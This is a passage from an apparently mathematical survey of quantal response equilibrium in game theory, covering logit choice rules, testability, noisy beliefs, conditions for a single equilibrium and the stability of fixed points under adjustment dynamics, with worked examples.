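The matrix of derivatives of the choice probabilities with respect to payoffs is symmetric, because its entries are the second derivatives of W and the order of differentiation doesn't matter. A small increase in the payoff to action j therefore lowers the probability of action i by as much as the same increase in the payoff to i would lower the probability of j.

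Its rows sum to zero. Adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the ranking of the totals unchanged, so it changes no probability.

It is also positive definite along feasible directions, meaning changes z that sum to zero, as changes in a player's probabilities must. Let dᵢⱼ be the entry in row i and column j. Entries off the diagonal are negative, since a better rival takes probability away. Because the rows sum to zero, the quadratic form reduces to

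Σ zᵢ dᵢⱼ zⱼ = Σ (−dᵢⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)²,

where the sum on the right runs over pairs i < j. This is positive unless all the entries of z are equal. If payoffs change by z, probability moves on balance toward the actions that gained.

For logit choice, let p be the column of the player's choice probabilities. Differentiating the formula gives λpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −λpᵢpⱼ elsewhere, or in matrix form

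λ(diag(p) − pp′).

With λ = 1 and p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the matrix is

| | Payoff 1 | Payoff 2 | Payoff 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 1 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Probability 2 | −0.15 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| Probability 3 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.16 |

If the payoff of action 1 rises by 0.1, its probability rises by about 0.025, of which 0.015 comes from action 2 and 0.010 from action 3. With two actions, a single rate is enough to describe the response. The probability p of the first action changes with its payoff advantage at rate λp(1 − p), which is largest, at λ/4, when p = 1/2. At the pennies QRE with λ = 0.5, this rate is 0.089 for Row and 0.116 for Column. The Jacobian of F is computed from rates like these.

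Hofbauer and Sandholm show that a smooth rule that can produce every list of positive probabilities comes from the cost model exactly when its derivative has all three properties. The shock model also imposes sign conditions on the higher derivatives. For example, when action j becomes more attractive, action i loses probability. It should lose less if a third action k has already improved, because some of the people who would have switched from i to j have already gone to k.

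The cost V(y) = −Σ ln yⱼ breaks this condition, so it has no shock model behind it. It gives action i probability 1/(c − uᵢ), where c is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The effect of k's improvement has the same sign as

pᵢ + pⱼ + pₖ − (Σ p³)/(Σ p²).

If actions i, j and k have 5% each and a fourth action has 85%, this expression is 0.15 − 0.84, which is negative, but in a shock model it must be positive. With three actions, the probabilities of i, j and k sum to one, so the expression is always positive and the counterexample no longer works. With two actions, the extra condition follows from the three properties, so the two models cover the same smooth rules.

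### Axioms instead of a story about noise

In their 2005 paper, Goeree and colleagues avoid the question of where noise comes from. They call a choice function regular if it satisfies four axioms:

- **Interiority:** every action has positive probability, whatever the payoffs.
- **Continuity:** the probabilities are continuous and differentiable functions of the payoffs.
- **Responsiveness:** raising the payoff of one action, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
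- **Monotonicity:** an action with a higher payoff has a higher probability.

The existence proof requires only that the choice probabilities be continuous. If both pennies players follow the logit formula with λ = −0.5, they are more likely to choose worse actions. F is still continuous, so it still has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, at p ≈ 0.37 and q ≈ 0.23. At this point, Row plays Up only 23% of the time, even though Up's expected payoff is 2.4 higher than Down's.

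Shocks that can take any value guarantee interiority, continuity (if the distribution is smooth enough) and responsiveness, but not monotonicity. Goeree and colleagues give an example with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 and independent normal shocks, where the shock to the worst action has variance 10 and the others have variance 0.01. The player picks the worst action whenever its shock is large enough and almost never picks the middle one. Goeree and colleagues put the worst action's probability at about one half, but a variance of 10 gives about 26%, which still violates monotonicity. Shocks do guarantee monotonicity if they are interchangeable, meaning that swapping the action labels leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are the simplest case.

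Some regular rules lie outside the shock model, including the power rule, a version of Luce's rule in which an action's strength is its payoff raised to the power 1/μ. With μ = 1 and payoffs of 1 and 2, raising the second payoff lowers the probability of the first action at rate 1/9, while raising the first payoff lowers the probability of the second action at rate 2/9. These rates differ, so the derivative matrix isn't symmetric, and neither additive shocks nor a cost can produce this rule. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that among rules that weight each action by a function of its own payoff alone, only logit fits either model.

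Some evidence favours the power rule. Scaling up every payoff by the same factor leaves its choice probabilities unchanged but makes logit players more precise. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment by Laury and Holt that raised the stakes from several dollars to several hundred. Choices did not become less variable, and the power rule fitted better.

| Rule | Shock model | Cost model | Regular |
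|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logarithmic cost, four or more actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Normal shocks with very unequal variances, three actions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Luce's power rule, positive payoffs | No | No | Yes |
| Logit with negative λ | No | No | No |

Each rule in the table is continuous, so each has an equilibrium in every finite game to which it applies.

### Can QRE fit any behaviour?

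QRE is hard to test when the modeller can choose any distribution for the shocks. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that in any game, every profile that gives each action positive probability is a QRE for some distribution of mean-zero shocks. This remains true if a player's shocks must be independent across actions, or if they must have the same distribution for every action, but not if both restrictions apply.

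Suppose that in the pennies game Column plays Left and Row plays Up 90% of the time each, so p = q = 0.9. Up is worth 8.8 more than Down, and logit choice with λ ≈ 0.25 reproduces Row's behaviour. Shocks can also explain why Column usually plays Left, even though Left is worth 1.6 less than Right. Suppose Right has no shock, and Left has a shock of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The average shock is 1.8 − 1.8 = 0. Column prefers Left whenever the shock is +2, which is 90% of the time, so (0.9, 0.9) is a QRE.

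Shocks with identical distributions can do the same if they depend on each other. For example, Right's shock could be spread evenly between −10 and 10, and Left's could equal Right's plus 2, minus 20 whenever that sum exceeds 10. Both shocks are then spread evenly over the same range, but Left's is higher by 2 in 90% of cases.

These constructions work because the observed frequencies determine each action's expected payoff. Each player then faces an ordinary individual choice, so a researcher can fit the shocks to one player at a time. More rounds of the same game do not change this. Haile and colleagues concluded that a good fit is informative only if the researcher has restricted the shocks in advance, not that QRE is wrong. Most applications restrict them by assuming logit. With one λ for both players, the logit equilibria of the pennies game form a single curve between (1/2, 1/2) and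 the Nash equilibrium.

Goeree and colleagues proposed the regularity axioms in response to an early draft of this criticism. Monotonicity alone excludes most outcomes of the pennies game, because it requires q to be at least 1/2 and p to be between 1/6 and 1/2. If q were below 1/2, Left would be better for Column, so p would be above 1/2. Up would then be better for Row, so q would be above 1/2, a contradiction. Since q is at least 1/2, Left is no better than Right, so p is at most 1/2. And p is at least 1/6, because otherwise Down would be better for Row and q would be below 1/2.

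The possible equilibria therefore lie in a rectangle, with p between 1/6 and 1/2 and q between 1/2 and 1. The rectangle covers 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of the box, and (0.9, 0.9) is well outside it. For a general payoff X of at least 1, this share is (X − 1)/(4X + 12), which is zero in ordinary Matching Pennies and never reaches one quarter. The axioms cannot narrow the region, because every point inside the rectangle is a logit QRE if each player can have a different λ. For example, p = 0.3 and q = 0.6 requires λ ≈ 0.25 for Row and 2.1 for Column.

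Comparing several games gives sharper tests if the shocks keep the same distribution when payoffs change. This assumption, which Haile and colleagues call invariance, is open to doubt because people may make bigger errors when more money is at stake. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, used it to build a test that does not require choosing a shock distribution. Under invariance, a player's choice probabilities in every game are slopes of the same convex function W. With two actions, the player must then choose the first action at least as often in games where its expected advantage is larger. With more actions, there are similar inequalities for cycles of games. In a series of laboratory pennies games, Melo and colleagues rejected QRE on the pooled data, but for more than half of the subjects taken individually, they could not reject it. The individual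 results are weaker evidence because one person's choices provide much less data.

Differences in precision between subjects cannot by themselves explain the pooled rejection. If every individual's choice rule is regular, the average rule is too, so the one-sixth restriction still applies. *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents* (Golman, 2011) shows that, under weak conditions, a population of shock-model players behaves on average like a single shock-model player. With enough actions, this average player's shocks cannot be independent draws from one distribution, even if every individual's are, so pooled data should not fit a logit rule exactly.

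### Noise in beliefs

*Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman 2022) replaces QRE's noisy responses and correct beliefs with exact best responses and noisy beliefs. In a noisy belief equilibrium, each player's belief is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on how often the opponent actually plays each action. The median of this distribution is the true frequency, and the distribution shifts upward when that frequency rises.

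In the pennies game, Row plays Up whenever the drawn belief about Left is above 1/6. Row's response to any one belief still jumps at 1/6, but Row's overall probability of playing Up is the probability of drawing a belief above 1/6, which varies continuously with p. The argument from Brouwer's theorem therefore works again. For example, suppose each player's belief is the true frequency with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for Left, shifted by a standard normal draw. The equilibrium is then p ≈ 0.24 and q ≈ 0.67. As in the QRE, Column plays Left and Row plays Up more often than in the Nash equilibrium.

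Friedman proves that within any one game of this type, noisy beliefs and regular QRE allow the same outcomes. For Row, the reason is that if p is above 1/6, the median belief is too, so Row plays Up more than half the time, as monotonicity also requires. Data in the rectangle therefore support noise of some kind, but we can't tell from them whether it is in actions or in beliefs.

Multiplying all payoffs by ten changes a logit QRE, but it leaves a noisy belief equilibrium unchanged because the threshold stays at 1/6. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always better, players with noisy beliefs never cooperate, but logit players sometimes do.

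Noise can also enter both beliefs and choices. In Osawa (2026), *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, each member of a large population observes k randomly chosen opponents, works out what each action would earn against that sample, and applies logit choice. The population's response is the average of these logit responses over all possible samples. Because this average is continuous in the true action frequencies, Brouwer's theorem again gives an equilibrium. As k grows, the response approaches ordinary logit choice.

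Small samples bias choices as well as adding noise. Suppose two matched players earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If half the population plays A, A's true advantage over B is 0.5, and a fully informed logit player with λ = 2 chooses A 73% of the time. A player who sees two opponents will see two A's, one of each, or two B's, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The estimated advantages are then 2, 0.5 and −1, which average 0.5, but the resulting probabilities of choosing A are 98%, 73% and 12%, which average only 64%. The choice curve flattens at the top, so overestimating A's advantage raises the probability of choosing A by less than underestimating it lowers that probability. Osawa shows that for large k this bias works like a bonus added to the payoffs of actions whose estimated payoffs vary more.

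Separating the two kinds of noise in data requires measuring beliefs. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) asked laboratory subjects both to choose an action and to state how often they expected the opponent to choose each action. Subjects played six pennies games that differed in one payoff, and they saw each game several times without feedback. Responsiveness held for both players in every game, meaning that subjects chose an action more often when their stated beliefs made it more valuable. Monotonicity failed for the player whose payoff varied. In each game, these subjects chose the worse action more than half the time over some range of beliefs. Their opponents held biased beliefs, greatly overestimating how often these subjects would go for the large payoff.

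Monotonicity is also the axiom that excludes five sixths of the outcomes in the pennies game, so this failure weakens the reply to Haile and colleagues. Friedman and Ward found that the failure could occur because subjects value each extra unit of payoff slightly less than the last. In that case monotonicity may still hold for the payoffs as subjects value them, but the borders of the rectangle would move. In a later version of the paper, Friedman and Ward estimate that noisy beliefs and noisy actions matter equally in explaining their data.

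## When is there only one fixed point?

The theorems so far guarantee at least one equilibrium, but some games have several. A simple example is a coordination game in which two players each choose A or B and earn 1 each if their choices match and nothing otherwise. If the other player chooses A with probability p, the expected payoff is p from A and 1 − p from B, so a logit player chooses A with probability L(λ(2p − 1)).

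At a fixed point both players must have the same p. The response rises with the other player's probability, so if player 1 chose A more often than player 2, player 2's response would put more weight on A than player 1's, a contradiction. The fixed points are therefore the solutions of p = L(λ(2p − 1)). Let m = 2p − 1, which runs from −1 (always B) to 1 (always A). Since 2L(x) − 1 = tanh(x/2), the equation becomes

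m = tanh(λm/2).

One solution is m = 0, where both players choose fifty-fifty. The tanh curve has slope λ/2 at zero and flattens on either side. If λ is at most 2, the curve stays below the diagonal for every positive m, and by symmetry zero is the only solution. If λ is above 2, the curve is above the diagonal just to the right of zero, but below it at m = 1, because tanh is always less than 1. The curve bends only downwards for positive m, so it crosses the diagonal exactly once in between, and by symmetry once at a negative m.

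At λ = 3 the three solutions are p ≈ 0.07, p = 0.5 and p ≈ 0.93. A player who expects A 93% of the time sees an advantage of 0.86 in choosing A, and therefore chooses it 93% of the time. The same holds for B. The model now makes three predictions about the same game at the same precision.

### When responses are weak

F has exactly one fixed point if it is a contraction, meaning that it maps any two points to points at most q times as far apart, for some fixed q below one. Stefan Banach proved this in 1922 for any contraction of a closed set into itself. F can't have two fixed points, because it would leave both where they are and so would not shrink the distance between them. A fixed point exists because, when F is applied repeatedly, each step is at most q times as long as the one before, so the steps add up to a finite distance and play converges. After t rounds, play is at most qᵗ times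 as far from the fixed point as it was at the start.

To apply the theorem, we need to know how much F can stretch a small change in the profile. F turns probabilities into payoffs and then payoffs into choices, so we can bound the two steps separately.

In a two-player game, or a network of players who each play two-player games with their neighbours, payoffs are linear in the other players' probabilities. The norm of a payoff matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Changes in a player's probabilities sum to zero, and adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs changes no choice, so we can subtract the average from each row and then from each column before taking the norm, which we call w. If both players have two actions and one player's payoffs are a, b in the top row and c, d in the bottom row, then w = |a + d − b − c|/2 for that player. In the coordination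 game, w = 1.

The choice step has the derivative λ(diag(p) − pp′). Let z be a change in payoffs with Euclidean length one. Then z′(diag(p) − pp′)z is the variance of a number drawn from the entries of z with probabilities p. If the lowest and highest entries are l and h, this variance is at most (h − l)²/4 ≤ (h² + l²)/2 ≤ 1/2. The choice probabilities therefore change by at most λ/2 times the size of the change in payoffs. The bound is reached when the player is split evenly between two actions and one gains what the other loses.

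The two steps together stretch distances by at most a factor of λw/2. So if λw < 2, F is a contraction, its fixed point is unique, and both iteration and the perturbed best response dynamic converge to it from every starting profile. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) gives this result. With several players, w is the norm of the matrix that contains all their payoffs. For two players, this is the larger of the norms of their payoff matrices. The constant 2 does not depend on the number of players or actions.

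The usual estimate guarantees a single fixed point only when λ times the norm of the payoff matrix is below 1. Wang gives two reasons for the difference. The older argument bounds the stretch of the choice step by λ instead of λ/2, and it uses the norm of the whole payoff matrix. Using the whole matrix can make the condition much stricter. Suppose we add 100 to every payoff in the coordination game, so that matching pays 101 and failing to match pays 100. The logit choices stay the same, but the norm rises from 1 to 201, so the old condition requires λ to be below about 0.005.

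In the original coordination game, the old condition covers λ < 1 and the new one covers λ < 2. Extra fixed points appear as soon as λ exceeds 2. A player who is sure that the other will choose A chooses it 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 88% of the time at λ = 2, so the new condition covers players who respond quite strongly to payoffs. The game also shows that 2 is the best possible constant for a test that uses only λ and w, because a test with a larger constant would wrongly imply that this game has a single fixed point for some λ above 2.

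Some games still have only one fixed point when λ is far above the limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, w = 1/2, so the test works only up to λ = 4. Cooperating always gives a player a payoff at least 4 lower than defecting, so each player cooperates with probability at most L(−4λ). The rate at which a player responds to the other is λ times that player's chance of cooperating times the chance of defecting. This product never exceeds 0.06, so F is a contraction at every precision.

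Whether F is a contraction also depends on how we measure distance. In the pennies game, w is 6 for Row and 2 for Column, so the test requires λ < 1/3 and fails at λ = 0.5. But applying F twice at λ = 0.5 takes Column's probability p to L(1 − 2L(6p − 1)). The slope of this function is never steeper than 2 × 1/4 × 6 × 1/4 = 0.75, so applying F twice is a contraction in p. Every fixed point of F is also a fixed point of F applied twice, so there is only one.

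Another family of tests adds up the absolute sizes of the influences between players. Wang compares the two approaches in a system of m populations with two actions each, where every population affects every other with the same strength but with mixed signs. Because many of the influences cancel, the Euclidean stretch factor stays at 1/2 for every m, while the measure based on absolute influences is √m/2, which is above one from m = 8. Tests based on absolute influences do better in a chain, where each player's payoffs depend only on the choices of players earlier in the chain. A chain has a single equilibrium at any λ, since we can solve for the players one at a time. Tests based on absolute influences show this, but the Euclidean test may not, because the norm of the whole system can be large.

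Limited information can also produce a contraction. Osawa shows that if each member of a large population observes a single opponent before making a logit choice, the equilibrium is unique in every game. This is because the population's response is an average of fixed responses, weighted by how often people see each action. In the coordination game, a person who has seen A chooses A with probability L(λ), and one who has seen B chooses A with probability 1 − L(λ). The slope of the response is 2L(λ) − 1, which is below one at every λ, so the population always ends up at fifty-fifty.

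### When interests are opposed

Contraction bounds ignore the direction of the players' influence on one another. In the pennies game, a rise in Column's probability of Left, p, makes Row go Up more often, which makes Column play Left less often. The fixed points solve p = L(λ(2 − 4L(λ(12p − 2)))). The right-hand side falls as p rises, so the two sides can be equal at only one value of p, whatever λ is.

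The same is true of every two-player zero-sum game, with any number of actions, and a short proof uses relative entropy. For two lists of positive probabilities, the relative entropy is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)),

which is zero if the lists are the same and positive otherwise.

Suppose p and q are both logit equilibria of the same game. Taking logarithms of the logit formula, ln pᵢ(a) equals λuᵢ(a, p) minus a number that is the same for all of player i's actions, and similarly for q. We subtract the two equations, multiply by pᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a) and add up over the actions. The constants drop out, because pᵢ and qᵢ both sum to one, and the result is

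D(pᵢ‖qᵢ) + D(qᵢ‖pᵢ) = λ Σ (pᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a)) (uᵢ(a, p) − uᵢ(a, q)).

Adding the two players' equations gives a right-hand side equal to λ times the following quantity: the players' total payoff at p, plus their total payoff at q, minus their total payoffs at the two profiles where one player follows p and the other follows q. In a zero-sum game every total is zero, so the right-hand side is zero. The relative entropies on the left cannot be negative, so they are all zero, and p = q.

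With more than two players, multiplying out produces terms like player 1's payoff from following p while everyone else follows q, and no single profile collects these terms for all the players. The proof still works if payoffs come from pairwise games on a network, as *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* shows. Let every player use a mixture with weight θ on q and 1 − θ on p. Because payoffs are sums of pairwise terms, the total payoff is quadratic in θ:

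(1 − θ)² × (total at p) + θ² × (total at q) + θ(1 − θ) × (total of the mixed terms).

If the whole game is zero-sum, this is zero for every θ, so the mixed terms sum to zero, as the proof requires. The individual pairs need not be zero-sum.

The result fails for three players without the pairwise structure. We can add a banker to the coordination game who has only one action and pays out whatever the other two win. The game is then zero-sum, but the other two players face the same choices, so the game still has three equilibria at λ = 3. The banker's loss depends on whether the other two match, so it is not a sum of pairwise payoffs.

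The fixed point can also be unique when players differ in precision and the game is zero-sum only after rescaling. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, prove uniqueness for pairwise networks in which some positive weights on the players make the weighted payoffs sum to zero. In the proof above, each player's relative entropies are then multiplied by that player's weight and divided by that player's λ. Both are positive, so the conclusion still holds. The lopsided pennies game belongs to this class because its payoffs sum to zero if we divide Row's payoffs by three and add to each player's payoffs an amount that depends only on the opponent's action.

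Without noise, a zero-sum network can have a continuum of Nash equilibria that give the players different payoffs. In the extreme case where every payoff is zero, every profile is a Nash equilibrium, but the only logit equilibrium is for everyone to choose uniformly. All of the players have to be noisy to guarantee a single equilibrium, because, as Leonardos and colleagues point out, several can exist if some players best respond exactly.

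The result also holds without the logit formula. *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* (Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2004) proves it for two players whose payoffs include a smooth, strictly convex penalty for choosing precisely. The proof uses the sum of what each player could gain, after the penalty, by switching to the noisy best response. This sum is never negative and is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In general it contains products of the two players' probabilities, which could give it several low points, but in a zero-sum game these products cancel and the sum is strictly convex. It therefore has at most one lowest point, so there is only one equilibrium. The theorem covers every two-player, two-action game whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed.

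### When interests are partly opposed

Most games are neither zero-sum nor pure coordination. The relative-entropy argument extends to them if we measure how far payoffs reward a shift in play. For any two profiles x and y, consider

Σ (xᵢ(a) − yᵢ(a)) (uᵢ(a, x) − uᵢ(a, y)),

summed over all the players and actions. It is positive if the actions that gain probability also tend to gain payoff. Let κ be the smallest number for which this sum is never more than κ times the squared distance between x and y. When κ is zero or negative, economists call the payoffs monotone.

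If x and y are both logit equilibria, the sum equals 1/λ times the relative entropies in both directions, as before. These add up to at least twice the squared distance between the profiles, which follows from an inequality that Wang proves for the curvature of entropy. Two different equilibria would therefore require 2 ≤ λκ. So the equilibrium is unique at every λ if payoffs are monotone, and otherwise whenever λκ < 2. Since κ is never larger than w, this condition covers every game that the contraction test covers. However, it does not make F a contraction, so it does not guarantee that iterating F converges.

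In *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022) give an easily checked form of the monotone case. They collect the payoffs, written as costs, in one matrix C. If C plus its transpose has no negative eigenvalue, the logit equilibrium is unique. They aim to design tolls and subsidies that lead to one predictable outcome, for example when two players will collide unless they make the same choice. To do this, they search for the cost matrix that passes this test and best serves the designer's goal.

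The monotone condition is restrictive for ordinary games. In a two-player game where neither player's payoffs from an action depend on that player's own probabilities, reversing the change in one player's probabilities reverses the sign of the whole sum. If the sum is negative for one change, it is positive for the reversed one, so the condition holds only if the sum is always zero. This limits it to zero-sum games, up to shifts in payoffs that affect no choice. Monotone payoffs are more common in large populations, where people's payoffs do depend on how many others make the same choice. For example, when drivers choose between congested roads, each road gets slower as more drivers use it.

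Emerson Melo's *A Variational Approach to Network Games* (2018) uses this approach to show that uniqueness of Nash equilibrium depends on the lowest eigenvalue of the network, how concave players' payoffs are, and how strongly the players interact. His *On the uniqueness of quantal response equilibria* (2022) extends the approach to QRE, for nested logit as well as ordinary logit, and applies it to network games. In a QRE, the noise acts as an entropy cost that makes each player's objective concave.

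Suppose every player on a network plays the coordination game with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Let G be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. Then κ is the largest eigenvalue of G. If players instead earn 1 for each neighbour they fail to match, the sign of every influence flips, and κ is minus the lowest eigenvalue of G. The table gives the largest λ with a single equilibrium for 101 players. It also gives the limit from Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, proves that any game played on every link has a single equilibrium if the noise 1/λ is large enough relative to the network and to how far the two players' interests coincide.

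| Network of 101 players | Matching pays | Mismatching pays | Limit from Hussain and colleagues, either game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, two neighbours each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Star, one centre | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Everyone linked | 0.02 | 2.00 | 0.01 |

In the ring, the limit for matching stays at 1 however many players there are. Hussain and colleagues stress this because earlier work had suggested that games with more players need ever more noise to settle down. The noise needed depends instead on how densely the players are connected. Hussain and colleagues' conditions are within a factor of two of the exact limit in five of the six cases.

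The exception is the fully linked network in which mismatching pays, where the exact limit is 200 times higher. A general drift towards A dies out there because it makes A worse for everyone, whereas when matching pays it makes A better for all 101 players. When mismatching pays, the changes that reinforce themselves are those in which some players move towards A and others move towards B by the same total amount. The effects of these moves nearly cancel out for each player, so the limit is 2, the same as for two players.

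### Counting fixed points

We can also count equilibria without comparing them. A fixed point of F is regular if det(I − DF) is not zero, where I is the identity matrix and DF is the Jacobian of F at that point. The index of a regular fixed point is the sign of this determinant, +1 or −1.

With one unknown, the index is the sign of 1 − F′(x). It is +1 where the curve of F crosses the diagonal from above to below, and −1 where it crosses from below to above. In a logit game the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it has exactly one more crossing of the first kind than of the second, and the indices sum to +1.

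To show this with more unknowns, we can build F up gradually. Let c be the profile in which everyone chooses uniformly, and let

F_s(x) = (1 − s)c + sF(x).

At s = 0, this map sends every profile to c, so c is its only fixed point. The Jacobian is zero, so the index is the sign of det(I), which is +1. At s = 1, the map is F. As s rises, the fixed points move, but they cannot reach the edge of the box because every output of F_s is in the interior. A fixed point keeps its index as long as it stays regular, since the determinant cannot change sign without passing through zero.

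New fixed points can appear only where the determinant is zero. With one unknown, the curve typically touches the diagonal and then crosses it at two points, once with a slope below 1 and once with a slope above 1. These two points have opposite indices, so the total does not change. By the homotopy invariance of the Brouwer degree, the total stays the same in any number of dimensions, including when more than two fixed points meet. The indices of F's fixed points therefore sum to +1 if all of them are regular.

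The number of fixed points is therefore odd, since the points with index +1 outnumber those with index −1 by exactly one. If every fixed point has index +1, there is only one. We can apply this test without finding the fixed points, because it is enough to show that det(I − DF) is positive everywhere in the part of the box where they could be.

For two players with two actions each, the calculation takes one line. Let a be the rate at which the first player's payoff advantage rises with the second player's probability, and let b be the same rate for the second player. At a fixed point (p, q),

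det(I − DF) = 1 − λ²ab × p(1 − p) × q(1 − q).

In the pennies game, the rates are 12 for Row and −4 for Column. Their product is negative, so the determinant is above 1 at every profile and every λ. This also proves that the equilibrium is unique. At λ = 0.5, the determinant is about 1.5.

In the coordination game both rates are 2. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the determinant is positive everywhere when 4λ² is below 16, which again gives the limit λ = 2. At λ = 3, the determinant is 1 − 36/16 = −1.25 at the fifty-fifty equilibrium and about 0.84 at each of the other two. The indices are therefore −1, +1 and +1, which sum to +1. The index of −1 at the fifty-fifty equilibrium is enough to show that there are at least two others. At λ = 2, the determinant at fifty-fifty is zero and the index is undefined, although the fixed point is still unique.

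The counting argument also covers the earlier conditions, because each makes the determinant positive. The determinant is the product of 1 − μ over all the eigenvalues μ of DF. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs whose factors multiply to a positive number, so the determinant can be zero or negative only if some real eigenvalue is at least one. This can't happen if F is a contraction, since every eigenvalue is then smaller than one in absolute value, or if payoffs are monotone, since no eigenvalue then has a positive real part.

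### A single fixed point can be unstable

A contraction has one fixed point, and iteration returns to it after any disturbance. The other tests in this section do not guarantee that return. For example, the pennies game has a single equilibrium with index +1 at every λ, but at λ = 10 iteration can cycle around the corners of the box.

Slower adjustment doesn't always help. Hofbauer and Hopkins cite a 1964 example by Lloyd Shapley, a game whose only equilibrium is mixed and is unstable under fictitious play, in which players best respond to the average of their opponent's past choices. Counting indices could not have revealed this instability. An index of −1 rules out stability because it requires a real eigenvalue above 1, but an index of +1 allows either stability or instability, since two eigenvalues above 1 give a positive product just as two below 1 do.

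## How does the Jacobian decide whether a fixed point is stable?

In the lopsided pennies game at λ = 10, players who respond to each other's latest probabilities never come near the equilibrium, but they would reach it if they changed their behaviour a little at a time. So whether a fixed point is stable depends on how players adjust.

### Three processes of adjustment

In iteration, everyone responds at once to last period's probabilities:

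x(t+1) = F(x(t)).

In partial adjustment, players move only part of the way towards that response:

x(t+1) = x(t) + α(F(x(t)) − x(t)).

The step size α is above 0 and at most 1, and α = 1 gives iteration. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) interprets the process as a model of large populations in which only a random fraction of people play in each round, so the population's probabilities move only that fraction of the way.

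The perturbed best response dynamic is the differential equation

dx/dt = F(x) − x.

Partial adjustment approaches this equation as the steps become smaller and more frequent. The equation also matters for stochastic fictitious play, in which each player responds noisily to the average of the opponent's past choices. After a thousand rounds, one more observation moves that average only about a thousandth of the way toward the new choice, so the steps shrink as play continues. Hofbauer and Hopkins cite a 1999 result by Benaïm and Hirsch that the differential equation predicts the long-run behavior of this kind of learning.

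All three processes have the same rest points, the fixed points of F, but they can behave very differently nearby. A fixed point is stable if play stays as close to it as we like, forever, provided it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if play that starts close enough also converges to it. If play near a fixed point circled it at a constant distance, the point would be stable but not asymptotically stable.

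### What happens to a small disturbance

Suppose play is at x* + z, where x* is a fixed point and z is a small disturbance. To first order, the response is F(x* + z) ≈ x* + DF z, where DF is the Jacobian at x*. Substituting this approximation into each process gives a linear rule for z.

| Process | Rule for the disturbance | Asymptotically stable if, for every eigenvalue μ of DF |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | z becomes DF z | the modulus of μ is below 1 |
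| Partial adjustment | z becomes (1 − α)z + α DF z | the modulus of 1 − α + αμ is below 1 |
| Perturbed best response dynamic | dz/dt = DF z − z | the real part of μ is below 1 |

Each real eigenvalue μ of DF has a direction in which DF multiplies a disturbance by μ, so t rounds of iteration multiply it by μᵗ. A complex pair of eigenvalues, a ± bi, corresponds to disturbances that rotate, and each round multiplies their size by the modulus √(a² + b²), if we measure size along suitable axes. Under the differential equation, a disturbance changes like exp((μ − 1)t). For a complex pair, its size then depends only on a, and b sets how fast it rotates.

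The condition for partial adjustment tells us how small the steps must be. With μ = a + bi, the squared modulus of 1 − α + αμ is

1 − 2α(1 − a) + α²((1 − a)² + b²),

which is below 1 exactly when

α < 2(1 − a) / ((1 − a)² + b²).

If a is below 1, the right-hand side is positive, so every sufficiently small α satisfies the inequality. If a is 1 or more, no positive α does. There are finitely many eigenvalues, so if all their real parts are below 1, one α can be small enough for all of them. The fixed point therefore passes the test for some step size exactly when every real part is below 1, which is also the condition for the differential equation.

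A fixed point is stable at step size α when all the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie inside a certain disc of radius 1/α in the complex plane. This disc touches the vertical line a = 1 from the left at the point 1. For α = 1 it is the unit disc. As α shrinks, the disc grows, always containing the earlier discs, and in the limit it covers everything to the left of the line. Smaller steps therefore never destroy stability, although they can slow the return to the fixed point.

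These tests are inconclusive when an eigenvalue lies exactly on the boundary, because stability then depends on the terms that the linear rule leaves out. Two games with one unknown show that the fixed point can be stable or unstable in this case.

In the coordination game, suppose both players have the same probability p of choosing A. At λ = 2, each round then replaces m = 2p − 1 with tanh(m). The slope at m = 0 is exactly 1, but tanh(m) is closer to zero than m is, so play still returns to fifty-fifty, though very slowly. Starting from m = 1, m is still about 0.12 after 100 rounds, so the players choose A 56% of the time. At λ = 1.8, each round multiplies m by 0.9 or less, and m is effectively zero after 100 rounds.

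The other game comes from the primer by Goeree and colleagues. Two people each choose high or low effort. High effort costs an extra 0.4 and brings each of them an extra 1 only if both choose it, so its expected advantage is p − 0.4 when the other person chooses it with probability p. At λ ≈ 6.9, the curve L(λ(p − 0.4)) touches the diagonal at p ≈ 0.18 and lies above it on both sides. If p starts slightly below 0.18, it rises to that point, but if it starts slightly above, it keeps rising to about 0.98. The point is unstable because small upward disturbances don't die out.

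The same gap appears for other learning rules. Hadiji and Sachs (2026), in *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes*, study players who multiply their current probabilities by exponentials of a payoff forecast. They prove stability when the largest eigenvalue modulus is below 1 and instability when it is above 1, but leave open the case where it equals 1.

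### Building the Jacobian

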